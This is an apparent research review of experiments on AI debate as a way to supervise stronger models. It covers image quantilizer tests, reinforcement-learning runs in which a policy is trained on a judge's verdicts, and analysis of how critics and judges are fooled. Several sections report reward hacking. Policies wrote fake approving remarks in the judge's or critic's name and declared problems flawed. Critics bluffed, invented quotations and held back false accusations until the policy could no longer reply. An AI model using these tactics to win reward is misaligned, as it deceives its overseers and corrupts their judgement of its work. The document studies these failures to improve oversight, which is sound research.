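An August 2026 experiment with images replaced the language models with an exhaustive search, so it could vary the optimisation pressure much more precisely. It updates the 2018 experiment in which a judge tried to recognise a digit from a few pixels. The author divided each image into 36 cells and trained a small neural network to name what the image showed from four random cells. The author then froze this network and used it as the judge.

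In the version without a critic, a form of consultancy, an advocate sees the whole image, names a class such as "7" or "coat", and reveals the four cells that best support it. In the debate, a critic chooses two of the four cells to make the judge doubt the advocate's class. The advocate names the class it expects to score highest, whether or not that class is correct. The advocate's accuracy is the share of images for which it names the correct class, so this share corresponds to the policy's accuracy in training.

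The author used quantilizers to set how hard the players optimise. Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers as a safer alternative to agents that always take the highest-scoring action. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as what a person might do, ranks the actions by expected value, and picks at random from the top n%. A 1% quantilizer therefore optimises harder than a 10% one.

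The random choice limits the damage from a mistaken ranking. A 10% quantilizer makes an action at most ten times as likely as in the trusted distribution, so its expected harm is at most ten times as high. If one action in 100 is a disaster that the ranking wrongly puts first, a maximiser always takes it, while a 10% quantilizer takes it one time in ten. Best-of-10 has the same tenfold cap.

In the image experiment, the trusted distribution is a random choice of cells. At full strength, the advocate picks the most convincing of the 58,905 possible sets of four cells. At zero strength, it has no control over the cells and names the class that the judge favours on average across all possible sets. The experiment used digits, clothing and small photographs, each in its original form and in a "whitened" form that removes the simplest statistical differences between classes.

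| Images | Zero strength | Single advocate, full strength | Four-turn debate, full strength | Classifier that sees the whole image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 93.5% | 90.4% | 95.3% | 99.2% |
| Digits, whitened | 94.7% | 72.0% | 93.3% | 99.7% |
| Clothing | 79.4% | 72.6% | 79.6% | 90.5% |
| Clothing, whitened | 72.5% | 50.6% | 73.6% | 97.0% |
| Photographs | 49.1% | 40.9% | 47.8% | 70.9% |
| Photographs, whitened | 44.4% | 31.5% | 40.3% | 69.6% |

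As the single advocate grew stronger, its accuracy fell almost steadily on all six sets of images, by 3.1 to 22.8 percentage points in total. With an equally strong critic, accuracy changed much less, ending between 4.0 points below and 1.8 points above where it started.

### A brake or a source of information?

The author's explanation is that the critic mostly limited what the advocate could show. A few of the 58,905 possible sets of four cells may make this particular judge classify a 7 as a 1. A single advocate at full strength will find any that exist. In a debate, the advocate controls only two of the four cells, so it can't complete a misleading set unless the critic's cells happen to fit.

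If the critic had also supplied useful information, debate should have clearly beaten the zero-strength advocate, but its lead never exceeded 2.9 points, even at the best strength for debate. On the whitened clothing, the judge could have been right 96.8% of the time if someone who recognised the image had picked the best four cells for it, yet full-strength debate reached only 73.6%. Training the judge instead on the cells that players chose removed debate's advantage over the single advocate, which also fits the idea that the critic acts as a brake.

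Arcadia Alignment's results partly agree with this. There too, having a critic mattered more than having a strong one, and much of the benefit came from averaging. In the image game, a stronger critic did make the advocate slightly more accurate in nearly every test, but the players could only show cells, not explain them. The critic of the random-walk program worked through a case the judge had not considered, which cannot be done by showing cells. The author suspects that arguments help most when a judge has the evidence but lacks the computing power to draw the conclusion, as with programs and proofs.

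The image task also makes limiting optimisation look unusually effective. Four random cells of a 7 usually look more like a 7 than like anything else, so an advocate that doesn't optimise at all is already quite accurate. Few of the questions debate is meant for are like this. The author gives the example of answering a question about a book from random lines, which would rarely contain the answer and might on average point to the wrong one.

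## What happened when a large model was trained on debate verdicts?

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues published evidence about what a policy learns to write in training, which selecting among finished answers cannot show. The evidence came from the training runs on competition mathematics that produced the debate about x, y and z.

The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the frozen judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. The judge could solve about 66% of them by itself. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so for most of the training a weaker model was supervising a stronger one. The researchers held out half of the problems to measure progress.

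They compared four sources of reward:

1. Under direct judging, the judge sees only the problem and the policy's solution.
2. In a debate, a critic replies to the solution before the judge votes.
3. In a longer debate, the policy also answers the critic.
4. With true answers, a program compares the policy's final answer with the answer key.

Training on true answers shows roughly how much this policy can learn from a reward without mistakes.

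### Telling a better policy from a fooled judge

When reward rises, the policy may be solving more problems or the judge may be accepting more mistakes. To find out which, Kenton and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with the answer key, using the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). Let TP be the number of correct answers that the judge accepts and FN the number it rejects. Let FP be the number of wrong answers that it accepts and TN the number it rejects. Then

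MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

A judge that is always right has an MCC of 1, and a judge that guesses has an MCC of about 0. In the invented example below, the policy gives 100 answers, of which 75 are always correct.

| | Correct, accepted | Correct, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected | Policy's reward | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 68 | 7 | 7 | 18 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
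| Policy fools the judge | 73 | 2 | 20 | 5 | 0.93 | 0.29 |
| Critic fools the judge | 45 | 30 | 5 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

When the policy learns to fool the judge, its reward rises from 0.75 to 0.93 without any gain in accuracy, and MCC falls by more than half. The judge still gets 78 of 100 verdicts right because most answers are correct, so its accuracy alone would hide much of the problem. MCC also falls if the critic persuades the judge to reject correct answers. The researchers therefore treat a fall in MCC during training as the sign of reward hacking.

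MCC can also shift slightly when the policy's accuracy changes, even if the judge's acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers stay the same. A judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones has an MCC of 0.62 when the policy is right 65% of the time and 0.60 when it is right 75% of the time.

### Accuracy with and without a critic

Under direct judging, the policy's reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell steadily. Accuracy peaked early and then declined. Kenton and colleagues report in their blog post that a policy learned to hack the judge in every setup where they trained it directly on the judge's verdicts.

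In the debates, reward rose more slowly and MCC stayed stable for much longer. Accuracy climbed to a slightly higher level and stayed there. It peaked at 72.6% under direct judging, 74.7% under debate and 77.3% with true answers. Debate therefore recovered

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

of the accuracy that direct judging lost compared with a perfect reward.

The gain of two percentage points is less certain than the reported statistics suggest. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but warn that this figure is too high. Their calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent, although success depends mostly on how hard the problem is. Eight failures on one very hard problem are therefore only slightly stronger evidence than one failure.

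There were also few training runs. The researchers pooled three runs of direct judging, which differed only in their random seeds, and four runs of debate, which differed in the critic's word limit or prompt. Even if every debate run had peaked above every direct-judging run, chance alone would produce that order one time in 35. The researchers also used the same answers to pick each run's best stretch and to measure its accuracy. This inflates the measured accuracy of every run, perhaps most for runs that stay near their best for a long time, because they have more stretches to choose from.

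The 45% figure is even less certain, because it depends on a single run with true answers. If that run had peaked one point higher, debate would have recovered 37% of the gap, and if it had peaked one point lower, debate would have recovered 57%.

### Why holding accuracy matters more than the peak

A developer who uses debate because there is no answer key cannot see when accuracy peaks. They see only the reward, which did not reflect the decline under direct judging. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes the general point that true quality may start to fall before the score that stands in for it stops improving, so even stopping when the reward levels off can be too late.

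A developer using direct judging would probably train past the peak and end up with accuracy below 72.6%. With debate, accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through the run, so a developer who stopped at any later point would have got a policy close to the best of the run. This difference matters more than the two-point gap between the peaks, and it is easier to see in a handful of runs.

### What the policy learned to write

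Under direct judging, the policy learned to follow its solution with comments posing as the judge, or as a critic that had found nothing wrong. About 90% of its answers did this by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The policy also wrote in an authoritative tone, relied on mathematical shortcuts and sometimes declared that a problem was flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

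One late example shows how an error earned reward. A boss adds letters 1 to 9 to a secretary's pile in order during the day, and the secretary always types the top one. At lunch we learn that the secretary has already typed letter 8. The task is to count the different orders in which the secretary might type the remaining letters after lunch.

The policy reasoned that each of letters 1 to 7 is either still in the pile or not, which gives 2⁷ = 128 possibilities. It assumed that letter 9 arrives next and that the secretary types it first. But letter 9 may arrive at any point in the afternoon, or the secretary may have typed it before lunch. If k of the first seven letters remain, letter 9 can go in any of k + 1 places in the order or be missing from it. Summing k + 2 over all 128 sets of remaining letters gives the right answer, 704.

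The policy then wrote a long series of approving remarks in the names of the judge and Bob, the critic, although this version of training had no critic. The real judge accepted the answer without noticing that its own summary put letter 9 last in the typing order, whereas the policy had put it first. Both orders are possible, which the policy's solution did not account for.

When a real critic was present, the impersonation did not develop, but the policy still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. Kenton and colleagues say they do not fully understand which kinds of hacking debate prevents or why. One plausible reason is that the policy can't convincingly invent a remark that Bob found no flaws when Bob has alleged one in his own message. Shortcuts in the mathematics may have survived because they take more skill to expose than this impersonation, which any critic could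 expose in a sentence.

A critic might not have caught the mistake about letter 9 either, because it is a misreading of the question, which critics often share.

The results also support the researchers' suggestion that tricks for persuading a judge transfer easily to new problems. When they trained on only a fifth of the data, learning from true answers gave much worse results on unseen problems, while the reward under direct judging fell less. With the full data, the gap between the reward on training problems and the reward on unseen ones was also much larger when the reward came from true answers.

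### How the critic behaved, and why it needed a word limit

The critic's usual instructions were to act as an "honest broker", confirming correct solutions and attacking only errors that change the answer. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did, because its reward depended only on defeating the policy. Critics instructed to argue against every solution ended up behaving the same way.

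Trained critics mostly either pointed to steps that the policy had skipped or not justified, or quibbled about the wording of the problem, such as whether its numbers had to be real. The judge found the criticisms of missing or unjustified steps convincing. Quibbles seldom won a majority of the judge's eight votes, but even one vote gave the critic a reward of 0.125, which was enough to sustain the behavior.

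In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks until it won on almost every problem, because this judge tends to favor longer arguments. The policy's accuracy collapsed, since it can't learn much mathematics when correct solutions lose as often as wrong ones. In their blog post, Kenton and colleagues attribute part of the critic's advantage to going second, because it can adapt its attack to the solution, while the policy must prepare for any attack. They think hacking the judge is the default result of training on debates unless something restrains the players.

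Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all prevented the takeover and led to similar accuracy, so the limit didn't need precise tuning. At 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated, but the policy's accuracy remained stable. The limit applies only to what the critic shows the judge, so the critic's private reasoning can be any length.

Some real errors take more explaining than the 150-word limit allows. In the debate about x, y and z, fewer than 100 words were enough only because the judge could check the critic's bare assertion for itself. A weaker judge would have needed a fuller explanation than the limit permits. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the restriction could make the judge miss subtle flaws. The limit protects correct answers from a long-winded critic, but it probably also prevents critics from exposing some wrong ones.

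To see when each side stopped improving, the researchers tested policies from one point in training against critics from slightly earlier or later points. Later critics beat the same policy more often until about 25% of the way through training, and later policies did better against the same critic until about 40%. After that, neither side clearly improved, and they did not seem to cycle back to old tactics.

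After the critic stopped improving, it and the frozen judge were effectively a fixed scorer, yet accuracy held steady for the rest of the run. Perhaps the policy could learn no other way to beat this critic, or perhaps it would have found one in a longer run.

### A weaker judge and an extra turn

Kenton and colleagues next weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve the problems on its own. When this judge scored answers directly, the policy hacked it very quickly. Adding a critic slowed the hacking, and letting the policy reply to the critic slowed it further. With the reply included, accuracy nearly matched that of ordinary debate with the normal judge.

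The critic's message already kept the normal judge reliable, and the extra rebuttal turn brought no further benefit. Elasky and colleagues also found no benefit from rebuttals in experiments without training, but they left open whether rebuttals could help during training. The results with the weakened judge are some evidence that they can.

The transcripts are less encouraging than the accuracy results. When the weak judge heard only the policy and one critique, critics relied on bluffs, inventing quotations and falsely accusing the policy of misreading the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. With the extra turn, the policy replied in bold type and capital letters and made its own accusations against the critic, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics.

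In one of these longer debates, the policy correctly solved a problem about two numbers for which xʸ = yˣ. The critic urged the judge to look closely at the policy's calculus but named no error. The policy replied that its derivative was standard and correct, and the judge ruled in its favour. Such a reply makes the reward more accurate when the criticism is empty, but it would also help a wrong answer win when the criticism is right. The experiment did not measure how often that happened.

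The faster hacking of the weak judge doesn't establish that hacking depends on how far the judge lags behind the policy, because weakening the judge also lowers its absolute ability. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) tried to separate the effects of the gap and absolute ability by training two small policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on grade-school mathematics. Wang paired each policy with several judges and used no critic.

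The size gap between judge and policy does not explain how quickly these judges were fooled. A 3-billion-parameter judge, about six times the size of the smaller policy, reached the point that Wang counts as being fooled after about 26 training steps. A 7-billion-parameter judge, only about five times the size of the larger policy, took about 90. Across 12 pairs, judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start ended up less deeply fooled.

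Twelve pairs were too few to rule out an effect of the gap. All but one of the judges were also at least as large as the policy they supervised, and the one smaller judge could solve the problems about as well as its policy. Still, the result gives a reason to doubt that a judge is safe just because it is stronger than the policy. In one case, the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted the policy's answer of 31 for the total number of pictures drawn by three children, when the correct sum was 5 + 8 + 28 = 41.

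### Policies told to give wrong answers

In another test, Kenton and colleagues instructed the policy to solve each problem correctly in private and then present a wrong answer with a subtle mistake. At first it followed the instruction, often clumsily, and some of its answers included a remark that it was supposed to be wrong.

One problem asked for the smallest whole number n such that n and its square root, cube root and so on up to its eighth root are all different when rounded down. The policy tried several cases, found that none worked, and gave 1024 anyway. The seventh and eighth roots of 1024 both round down to 2, and the right answer is 4096. The judge first wrote that 1024 was the known answer to this competition problem, but then recalculated the eighth root and rejected the solution.

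The instruction never changed, but the policy learned during training to ignore it. With or without a critic, accuracy rose to about the same peak as in ordinary training, and debate kept its advantage. The researchers suggest that the policy could win more easily by solving the problem than by defending a deliberate mistake. Under direct judging by the weak judge, the policy still ended up hacking, but this took longer than usual because it spent about the first 20% of training learning to ignore the instruction.

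In one version with the weakened judge, the researchers also told the critic to mislead. The critic kept inventing errors throughout training and the judge's verdicts got worse, but the policy reached roughly the same peak accuracy as in a normal debate. A policy can evidently learn a lot of mathematics from a judge that makes many mistakes.

The researchers call this a mild test, since a model that gives wrong answers only because of a prompt may be easier to correct than one that has learned to deceive. It is also a poor stand-in for errors that critics cannot expose. The policy could already produce the right answer as well as the wrong one it had made up, and training could favour the right one because the judge accepted it more often. When a policy cannot produce the right answer, training has no such alternative to favour.

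### Changes that did not help

In a preliminary experiment, Kenton and colleagues had the judge compare two solutions, and the policy hacked the judge faster than before. Each comparison used seven judgements, to match the direct-judging run beside it. A correct solution could reveal what is wrong with the other, which would make comparison a simpler remedy than a critic, but the judge often preferred a solution for reasons other than correctness. Asking for preferences trained the policy towards those reasons more efficiently.

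The researchers also tried making solutions easier to check by requiring short, numbered steps. Accuracy peaked lower than under ordinary direct judging and then fell faster, possibly because the policy put effort into the format instead of the mathematics. In early experiments with debate itself, allowing draws or using critics that did not learn gave results similar to or worse than direct judging, so they concluded that the critic has to train along with the policy.

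These experiments were less thorough than the main comparison, and some of the ideas might work with a better design. They still show that giving the judge more text, or easier text, is not enough to explain debate's success.

### Critics that knew the truth but could not convince the judge

The critic's reward levelled off early in the main runs. To find out whether the critic could have done better, the researchers froze the policy and trained the critic, this time with the answer key. Some critics were rewarded for correctly saying whether a solution was right, and others were rewarded when the judge reached the correct verdict after reading their message.

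The first group learned to classify solutions reasonably well, including solutions to unseen problems, while the second group improved only slowly. The two rewards are not directly comparable, but the contrast suggests that difficulty persuading the judge limited even a model that could tell whether the answer was right. The researchers think the judge's votes may have been too random to learn from, or that the judge may have stuck to its initial judgment.

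The judge's instructions may have added to the difficulty. The judge must decide whether the final answer is correct, regardless of the quality of the reasoning. A critic can therefore prove that a step is invalid without showing that the answer is wrong, since flawed reasoning sometimes leads to the right number. To be certain, the judge has to work out the answer itself, which debate was supposed to make unnecessary.

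In this experiment, part of the loss came from explaining and persuading rather than finding. A cleverer critic alone might therefore leave many wrong answers unexposed. But the critics in this test had to defend correct solutions as well as attack wrong ones, so we can't use their slow progress to estimate how many errors slipped through the main runs at these two stages.

### Did slower training merely delay the hacking?

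The debate runs differed from direct judging in more than the presence of a critic. Kenton and colleagues quartered the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, to keep two-player training stable. Each problem trained either the answer or the critique, so only about half of the batch trained the policy's answers.

If these two effects multiply, the policy's answers changed at an eighth of the usual speed, and a complete debate run would correspond to the first eighth of a direct-judging run. Under direct judging, impersonation reached 90% of answers 30% of the way through the run, so the debate run might have ended before the worst hacking could appear.

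Learning rates can make this kind of difference. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), one model trained with a variant of training on human preferences stayed stable at a low learning rate but over-optimised its reward at a rate ten times higher. Across model sizes, lower rates made reward hacking less severe but did not fully prevent it.

Several results suggest that slower training is not the whole explanation:

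- A slowed-down copy of the same process should reach the same peak later, whereas debate reached a higher one. A lower learning rate might raise the peak a little by itself, however.
- Accuracy under debate stopped rising at about 40% of the run. A policy that was merely behind schedule would more likely still have been improving.
- The policy in the debate runs changed a great deal. It unlearned an explicit instruction to give wrong answers, and its critiques went from frequent concessions to almost none.
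- With the weakened judge, MCC fell noticeably even with a critic. If those runs used the same reduced learning rate, slow training did not protect a judge that was easy to fool.

The comparison between shorter and longer debates has the same weakness. With three turns to choose from, only a third of the problems train the opening answer. Slower training alone would therefore make the longer debate the most stable, followed by the shorter debate and then direct judging. The researchers found this same order with the weak judge.

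A fairer comparison would plot accuracy against how far each policy has moved from its starting point. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes the standard graphs of over-optimisation, which do this by putting KL divergence on the horizontal axis. Kenton and colleagues instead plot their results against training steps. Wang recorded both measures for the pair of judges above and found a similar contrast. The smaller judge was fooled 2.6 times sooner in steps and 2.3 times sooner in KL divergence (with a lower threshold for counting it as fooled). Running direct judging for longer at a quarter of the learning rate would be an even simpler check. Debate itself probably reduced hacking, but without such a check we don't know how much of the delay it caused.

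### Which wrong answers still earned reward?

At its peak, the policy trained on debates still got about 25% of the problems wrong. The policy trained on true answers got about 23% wrong, so most of the remaining problems were probably too hard for this model under any reward. If all of the policy's attempts at a problem are wrong, rewarding the most convincing one teaches the policy to be more convincing when it is wrong. Accuracy doesn't show this change because it stays at zero.

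MCC can reflect such a change but cannot show how many wrong answers were rewarded. With the same 75 correct and 25 wrong answers, a judge that accepts all the correct answers and 10 of the wrong ones rewards 40% of errors and has an MCC of 0.73. A judge that rejects all the wrong answers and 14 of the correct ones rewards no errors, yet its MCC is nearly the same, at 0.72. MCC can therefore stay stable while a judge gradually shifts from harmlessly rejecting correct answers to rewarding wrong ones, provided the two changes roughly balance.

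Wang reports that under direct judging, judges late in training accepted between 47% and 99% of the wrong answers, depending on the judge and the policy. Kenton and colleagues do not report the equivalent share for debate. They also do not separate the errors the judge accepted into those the critic overlooked, those it explained badly and those it failed to persuade the judge about. From a partly automated review of transcripts, they describe habits such as shortcuts, but they do not count how often these habits led to rewarded mistakes.

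The answer key contains only final answers, so even a full count would miss invalid arguments that reach the right number. We therefore cannot tell from the experiment whether debate made the policy's reasoning more trustworthy.

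## What happens when critics win with false accusations?

In early runs by Kenton and colleagues without a word limit, critics won almost every debate while the policy's accuracy collapsed. In another experiment from 2026, by Wells, Velja, Feng and Pfau, critics also learned to defeat correct answers, but the policy kept getting better at mathematics. Kenton and colleagues discuss this experiment as concurrent work with a similar design.

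Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, an open model, served as both the policy and the critic. The judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, in one set of runs and the Qwen model in another. The questions came from the two hardest of the five levels in MATH, a collection of competition problems. In the two-turn debate, the policy answered, the critic attacked the answer and the judge ruled. The four-turn debate added a reply from the policy and then a closing statement from the critic. For comparison, the researchers also trained one policy as an advocate with no critic and another on the true answers.

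With the Llama judge, accuracy on unseen questions rose in all four runs. As the researchers had expected, it rose most with true answers and least for the lone advocate, with both debates in between. With the Qwen judge, the four runs were hard to tell apart. That judge could already distinguish right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly at the start of training, so a critic had little to add.

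Meanwhile, in the four-turn debate, the Llama judge's agreement with the answer key fell sharply after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct answers. The Qwen judge worsened in the same way, but more slowly and less severely. Even when the policy came to predict rejection for most of its answers, its accuracy kept rising.

### How the critics won

Wells and colleagues read transcripts to find out why the judge was rejecting correct answers. The critic had learned to condemn every answer in strong language, for instance by objecting that it "fails to meet the standard of a complete proof". MATH problems ask for a final answer, so this complaint can apply to a correct solution. A critic can make it without understanding the problem.

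In the four-turn debate, the critic learned to withhold its accusation until its closing statement. It first said that the answer appeared correct, then declared it incorrect after the policy had used its only reply. The researchers call this a back-stab.

The critic is rewarded for persuading the judge that the answer is wrong but not for being honest, and it always speaks last. The researchers blame these two features of the game and propose changing both. A stronger judge slowed the change in the critic's behaviour but did not prevent it, so they expect similar results with other models and tasks.

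A strong policy probably makes the problem worse, because as the policy improves, more of the critic's possible reward depends on false accusations. Kenton and colleagues point out that the Qwen model had largely mastered MATH before training. If 80% of the policy's answers are correct and the judge always rules correctly, a critic can win at most 20% of its debates. To win more, it has to get the judge to reject correct answers.

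### Why the policy kept improving

The policy learns from how each answer's reward compares with the average over eight debates on the same question. If the critic lowers all eight rewards by 0.4, the average also falls by 0.4, so the update to the policy stays the same.

Suppose 80% of the policy's answers to a question are correct. Let g be the share of correct answers the judge accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. A correct answer then gets 0.2g more reward than average, and a wrong one gets 0.8g less. The table shows four invented cases.

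| Effect of the critic | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Verdicts that are right | Correct answer's reward, relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild criticism | 90% | 50% | 82% | +0.08 |
| Harsh criticism that hurts all answers equally | 45% | 5% | 55% | +0.08 |
| The critic wins almost every debate | 4% | 2% | 23% | +0.004 |
| Criticism that hurts correct answers more | 10% | 20% | 24% | −0.02 |

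The judge is far worse in the second case than in the first, but the policy's incentive to give correct answers is just as strong. Something like this may have happened in the four-turn run.

In the third case, correct answers have only a twentieth of their former advantage. If the judge votes once on each answer, then about 75% of the time it rejects all eight answers to a question, and the policy learns nothing from those debates. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves a related result, that a policy can learn slowly even from a perfectly accurate reward model if the rewards barely differ among the answers the policy tends to write.

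In the fourth case, training makes the policy worse, even though the judge is right slightly more often than in the third. The judge's overall accuracy therefore doesn't show whether training improves the policy.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive an equation for this kind of learning. If p is the share of wrong answers, its rate of change is proportional to

−(g/σ) × p²(1 − p)²,

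where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, by which many training algorithms divide. Wrong answers become rarer if g is positive and more common if it is negative. If g is zero, they show no trend in either direction. The researchers tested this by training a model with 3 billion parameters on Python problems and corrupting the rewards by different amounts. Accuracy rose when g was positive and fell when it was negative. According to their analysis, halving a positive g roughly doubles the training time but leads to the same final accuracy.

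A judge's mistakes may also do less harm when they affect all the answers to a question together. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained a model on short Python problems while reversing 10% of the test results. The final score was 0.883 when they reversed the results for all of a question's answers at once and 0.863 when they reversed results one answer at a time, compared with 0.884 without any errors. They ran the one-at-a-time version only twice, so the difference is suggestive at best.

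Reversing all the results for a question makes the model learn the opposite of what it should from that question, but the other 90% of questions outweigh this. Reversing results one answer at a time can scramble the order of the answers within a question. A spurious critique that lowers every answer's reward by the same amount leaves that order unchanged, so it is less harmful than its effect on the judge's accuracy suggests.

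### How much does the rise in accuracy show?

Wells and colleagues call their results preliminary. They show one random seed and one dataset, although they report that other runs gave consistent results. They say they were partly aiming for a positive result and put more work into the debate prompts than into the lone advocate's. They did not test how much each part of the setup contributed, including a note in the debaters' instructions about seeking the truth.

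Wells and colleagues did not include a control with a fixed critic, one that does not learn. In Arcadia Alignment's selection experiments, a stronger critic did not clearly improve accuracy over an ordinary one. A fixed critic might therefore have given Wells and colleagues the same improvement without learning to make false accusations. However, Kenton and colleagues got poor results with fixed critics in their early runs.

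The debaters were also limited to 768 tokens for each piece of writing, including private reasoning. Kenton and colleagues believe the researchers set this limit to weaken a policy that otherwise found the problems too easy. Some of the rise in accuracy may therefore come from the policy learning to finish its solutions within the limit. Even a poor judge can notice that a solution breaks off halfway, which might help explain why the lone advocate improved too. Plesner and colleagues likewise could not fully separate better programming from better formatting in their experiment.

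Plesner and colleagues cite earlier work in which Qwen models improved at mathematics even when the rewards were incorrect, and a later study that disputes how harmless such rewards are. So a Qwen model's improvement on MATH is weak evidence that the judge's verdicts still contained much information about the truth. Debate did better than the lone advocate with the same model and token limit, but with only one seed, the difference could be due to chance.

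### Could false accusations protect real errors?

A critic that attacks every answer could leave more real errors unexposed. Wells and colleagues did not test this, so it is an inference from the experiments and the way rewards work.

A critic that wins with false accusations has little to gain from finding real errors. If a stock accusation already wins 97% of debates, finding the real error can raise the critic's average reward by at most 0.03. Different critiques then earn nearly identical rewards, so the critic learns almost nothing from comparing them. It may never learn to find the harder errors, and it could lose some of its existing skill as training changes its weights.

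The critic also affects which answers the policy learns to write. If it calls every answer incomplete, the judge will tend to accept solutions that set out every step more often than others, even if some steps are wrong. In the following invented example, the judge accepts 19% of all answers.

| Kind of answer | Share of answers | Accepted by the judge | Reward relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|
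| Correct and brief | 40% | 10% | −0.09 |
| Correct and fully written out | 30% | 40% | +0.21 |
| Wrong and careless | 25% | 2% | −0.17 |
| Wrong and fully written out | 5% | 50% | +0.31 |

The judge accepts 23% of the correct answers and 10% of the wrong ones, so g is positive. Accuracy rises at first, because training removes careless errors and favours full, correct solutions. But training favours polished wrong answers most and discourages brief correct ones. A developer who tracked accuracy would see the policy improve while its remaining errors became harder to expose.

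As in the earlier example of rising pressure, this result depends on the judge accepting polished errors slightly more often than polished correct answers. If the judge accepted only 35% of the polished errors, they would still earn much more reward than brief correct answers, but the policy would eventually favor polished correct answers.

The equation from Rad and colleagues does not account for this problem because it gives every wrong answer the same chance of being accepted. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, accuracy sometimes collapsed even though the checker accepted very few wrong answers at the start.

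The same study shows how a policy can adapt to a checker that rejects correct answers. In one experiment, the checker rejected every answer written in English, which at first included almost all the correct ones. This only delayed learning. One model started answering in Chinese, another added repetitive English words that confused the language detector, and both went on to improve at arithmetic. Because this checker never accepted a wrong answer, the models still had to get the arithmetic right. In a debate, though, a policy might learn to avoid the critic's usual complaint and be rewarded even when its answer is wrong.

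False accusations could also improve the policy's solutions. If critics keep claiming that steps are missing, the policy may write out more of its reasoning and find its own mistakes. A fuller solution also gives a critic more to check, although this helps only if the critic still looks for real errors.

To find out which effect is stronger, researchers could collect right and wrong answers to the same questions, have critics from successive points in training attack them, and use the same judge to score every answer. Because the answers would stay fixed, the scores would show the effect of the critic's training separately from any change in the policy. Plesner and colleagues similarly recommend measuring differences in reward among answers to the same question, as well as overall error rates.

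If indiscriminate attacks protect errors, the gap between the judge's scores for right and wrong answers should narrow as the critic trains, and a wrong answer should get the highest score on more questions. Researchers could then remove the false accusations from the transcripts and have the judge score the answers again. If the gap widened, that would be good evidence that the accusations had narrowed it.

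## Which changes to the debate could stop unexposed errors being rewarded?

A wrong answer keeps its reward if the critic does not find the error, cannot explain it or fails to persuade the judge. Most proposed changes to debate address only one of these failures, and some make another worse. For example, the word limit that Kenton and colleagues imposed stopped critics from overwhelming the judge with false objections but left them less room to explain real ones.

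### Training the critic alongside the policy

A frozen critic keeps the same blind spots, so the policy has the whole training run to find them. If the critic is trained too, it earns reward for exposing whatever errors the policy has started to make.

Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, tested a cooperative version of this idea on creative writing and research reports. The critic comments on a draft and the policy revises it. A language model then scores the critic on whether it named a real weakness, whether the policy followed the advice and whether that part of the text improved. The policy is trained to prefer its better revisions to its drafts. A critic with 8 billion parameters trained this way did better than an untrained one with 120 billion. Training the critic and the policy in turn worked better than training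 the critic once and leaving it fixed.

These critics were trying to help the policy, and language models scored the results, so an error that all the models missed would not have lowered the scores. Larger untrained critics wrote critiques that a judge rated more highly, but the same policy's revisions improved hardly any more than with smaller critics. The value of a critique depends on what its reader can do with it, so this finding still matters for debate, where the reader is the judge.

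A critic also learns only from the critiques it writes. Training compares several critiques of the same answer, and if none of them exposes the error, they earn about the same reward and the critic learns nothing. Suppose a critic would convincingly demonstrate some bug once in 1,000 attempts. If it writes eight critiques each time the bug appears, at least one of them will demonstrate the bug less than 1% of the time, so the policy earns full reward for the bug nearly every time. Training therefore helps more with errors that the critic can already expose occasionally than with errors it never exposes.

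### Does the critic have to train at all?

Kenton and colleagues concluded that the critic needs training, because debates with frozen critics did no better than direct judging. Arcadia Alignment, however, found that an ordinary untrained critic improved accuracy on programs, puzzles and proofs, and that selecting stronger critiques added no measurable benefit. Both findings are tentative, since the first comes from preliminary runs and Arcadia Alignment calls its evidence on stronger critics inconclusive. They may not conflict, because differences between the experiments could explain the results.

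The most important difference is probably that Arcadia Alignment's policy wrote all its answers before any critic saw them, so it never learned from their criticism. Suppose a critic tests every program on the smallest possible input. Among 50 programs written without that critic in mind, only a few will be right on the smallest input and wrong elsewhere, so the critic is useful. A policy in training could learn to get the smallest input right on every problem, and a frozen critic would then stop catching its mistakes. A critic that was also training would get more reward by moving on to larger inputs. This fits Arcadia Alignment's suggestion that stronger critics may start to matter only once the policy has learned to beat the ordinary one.

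The untrained critic in the selection experiment also benefited from averaging over 50 critiques, whereas a solution in the training runs normally received only one.

The critics' instructions may also have mattered. Arcadia Alignment forbade its critics to concede, whereas Kenton and colleagues usually told theirs to confirm correct solutions. A frozen critic told to do this would keep endorsing the errors it missed, which could be worse than having no critic. If these explanations are right, a frozen critic is good enough for light optimisation, but a long training run needs a critic that improves along with the policy.

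### Giving the critic tools

The critics in both studies could not run code, and those in the study by Kenton and colleagues also had no calculator or search engine. By running a short script, a critic could have found an input that breaks the factory program and shown it to the judge.

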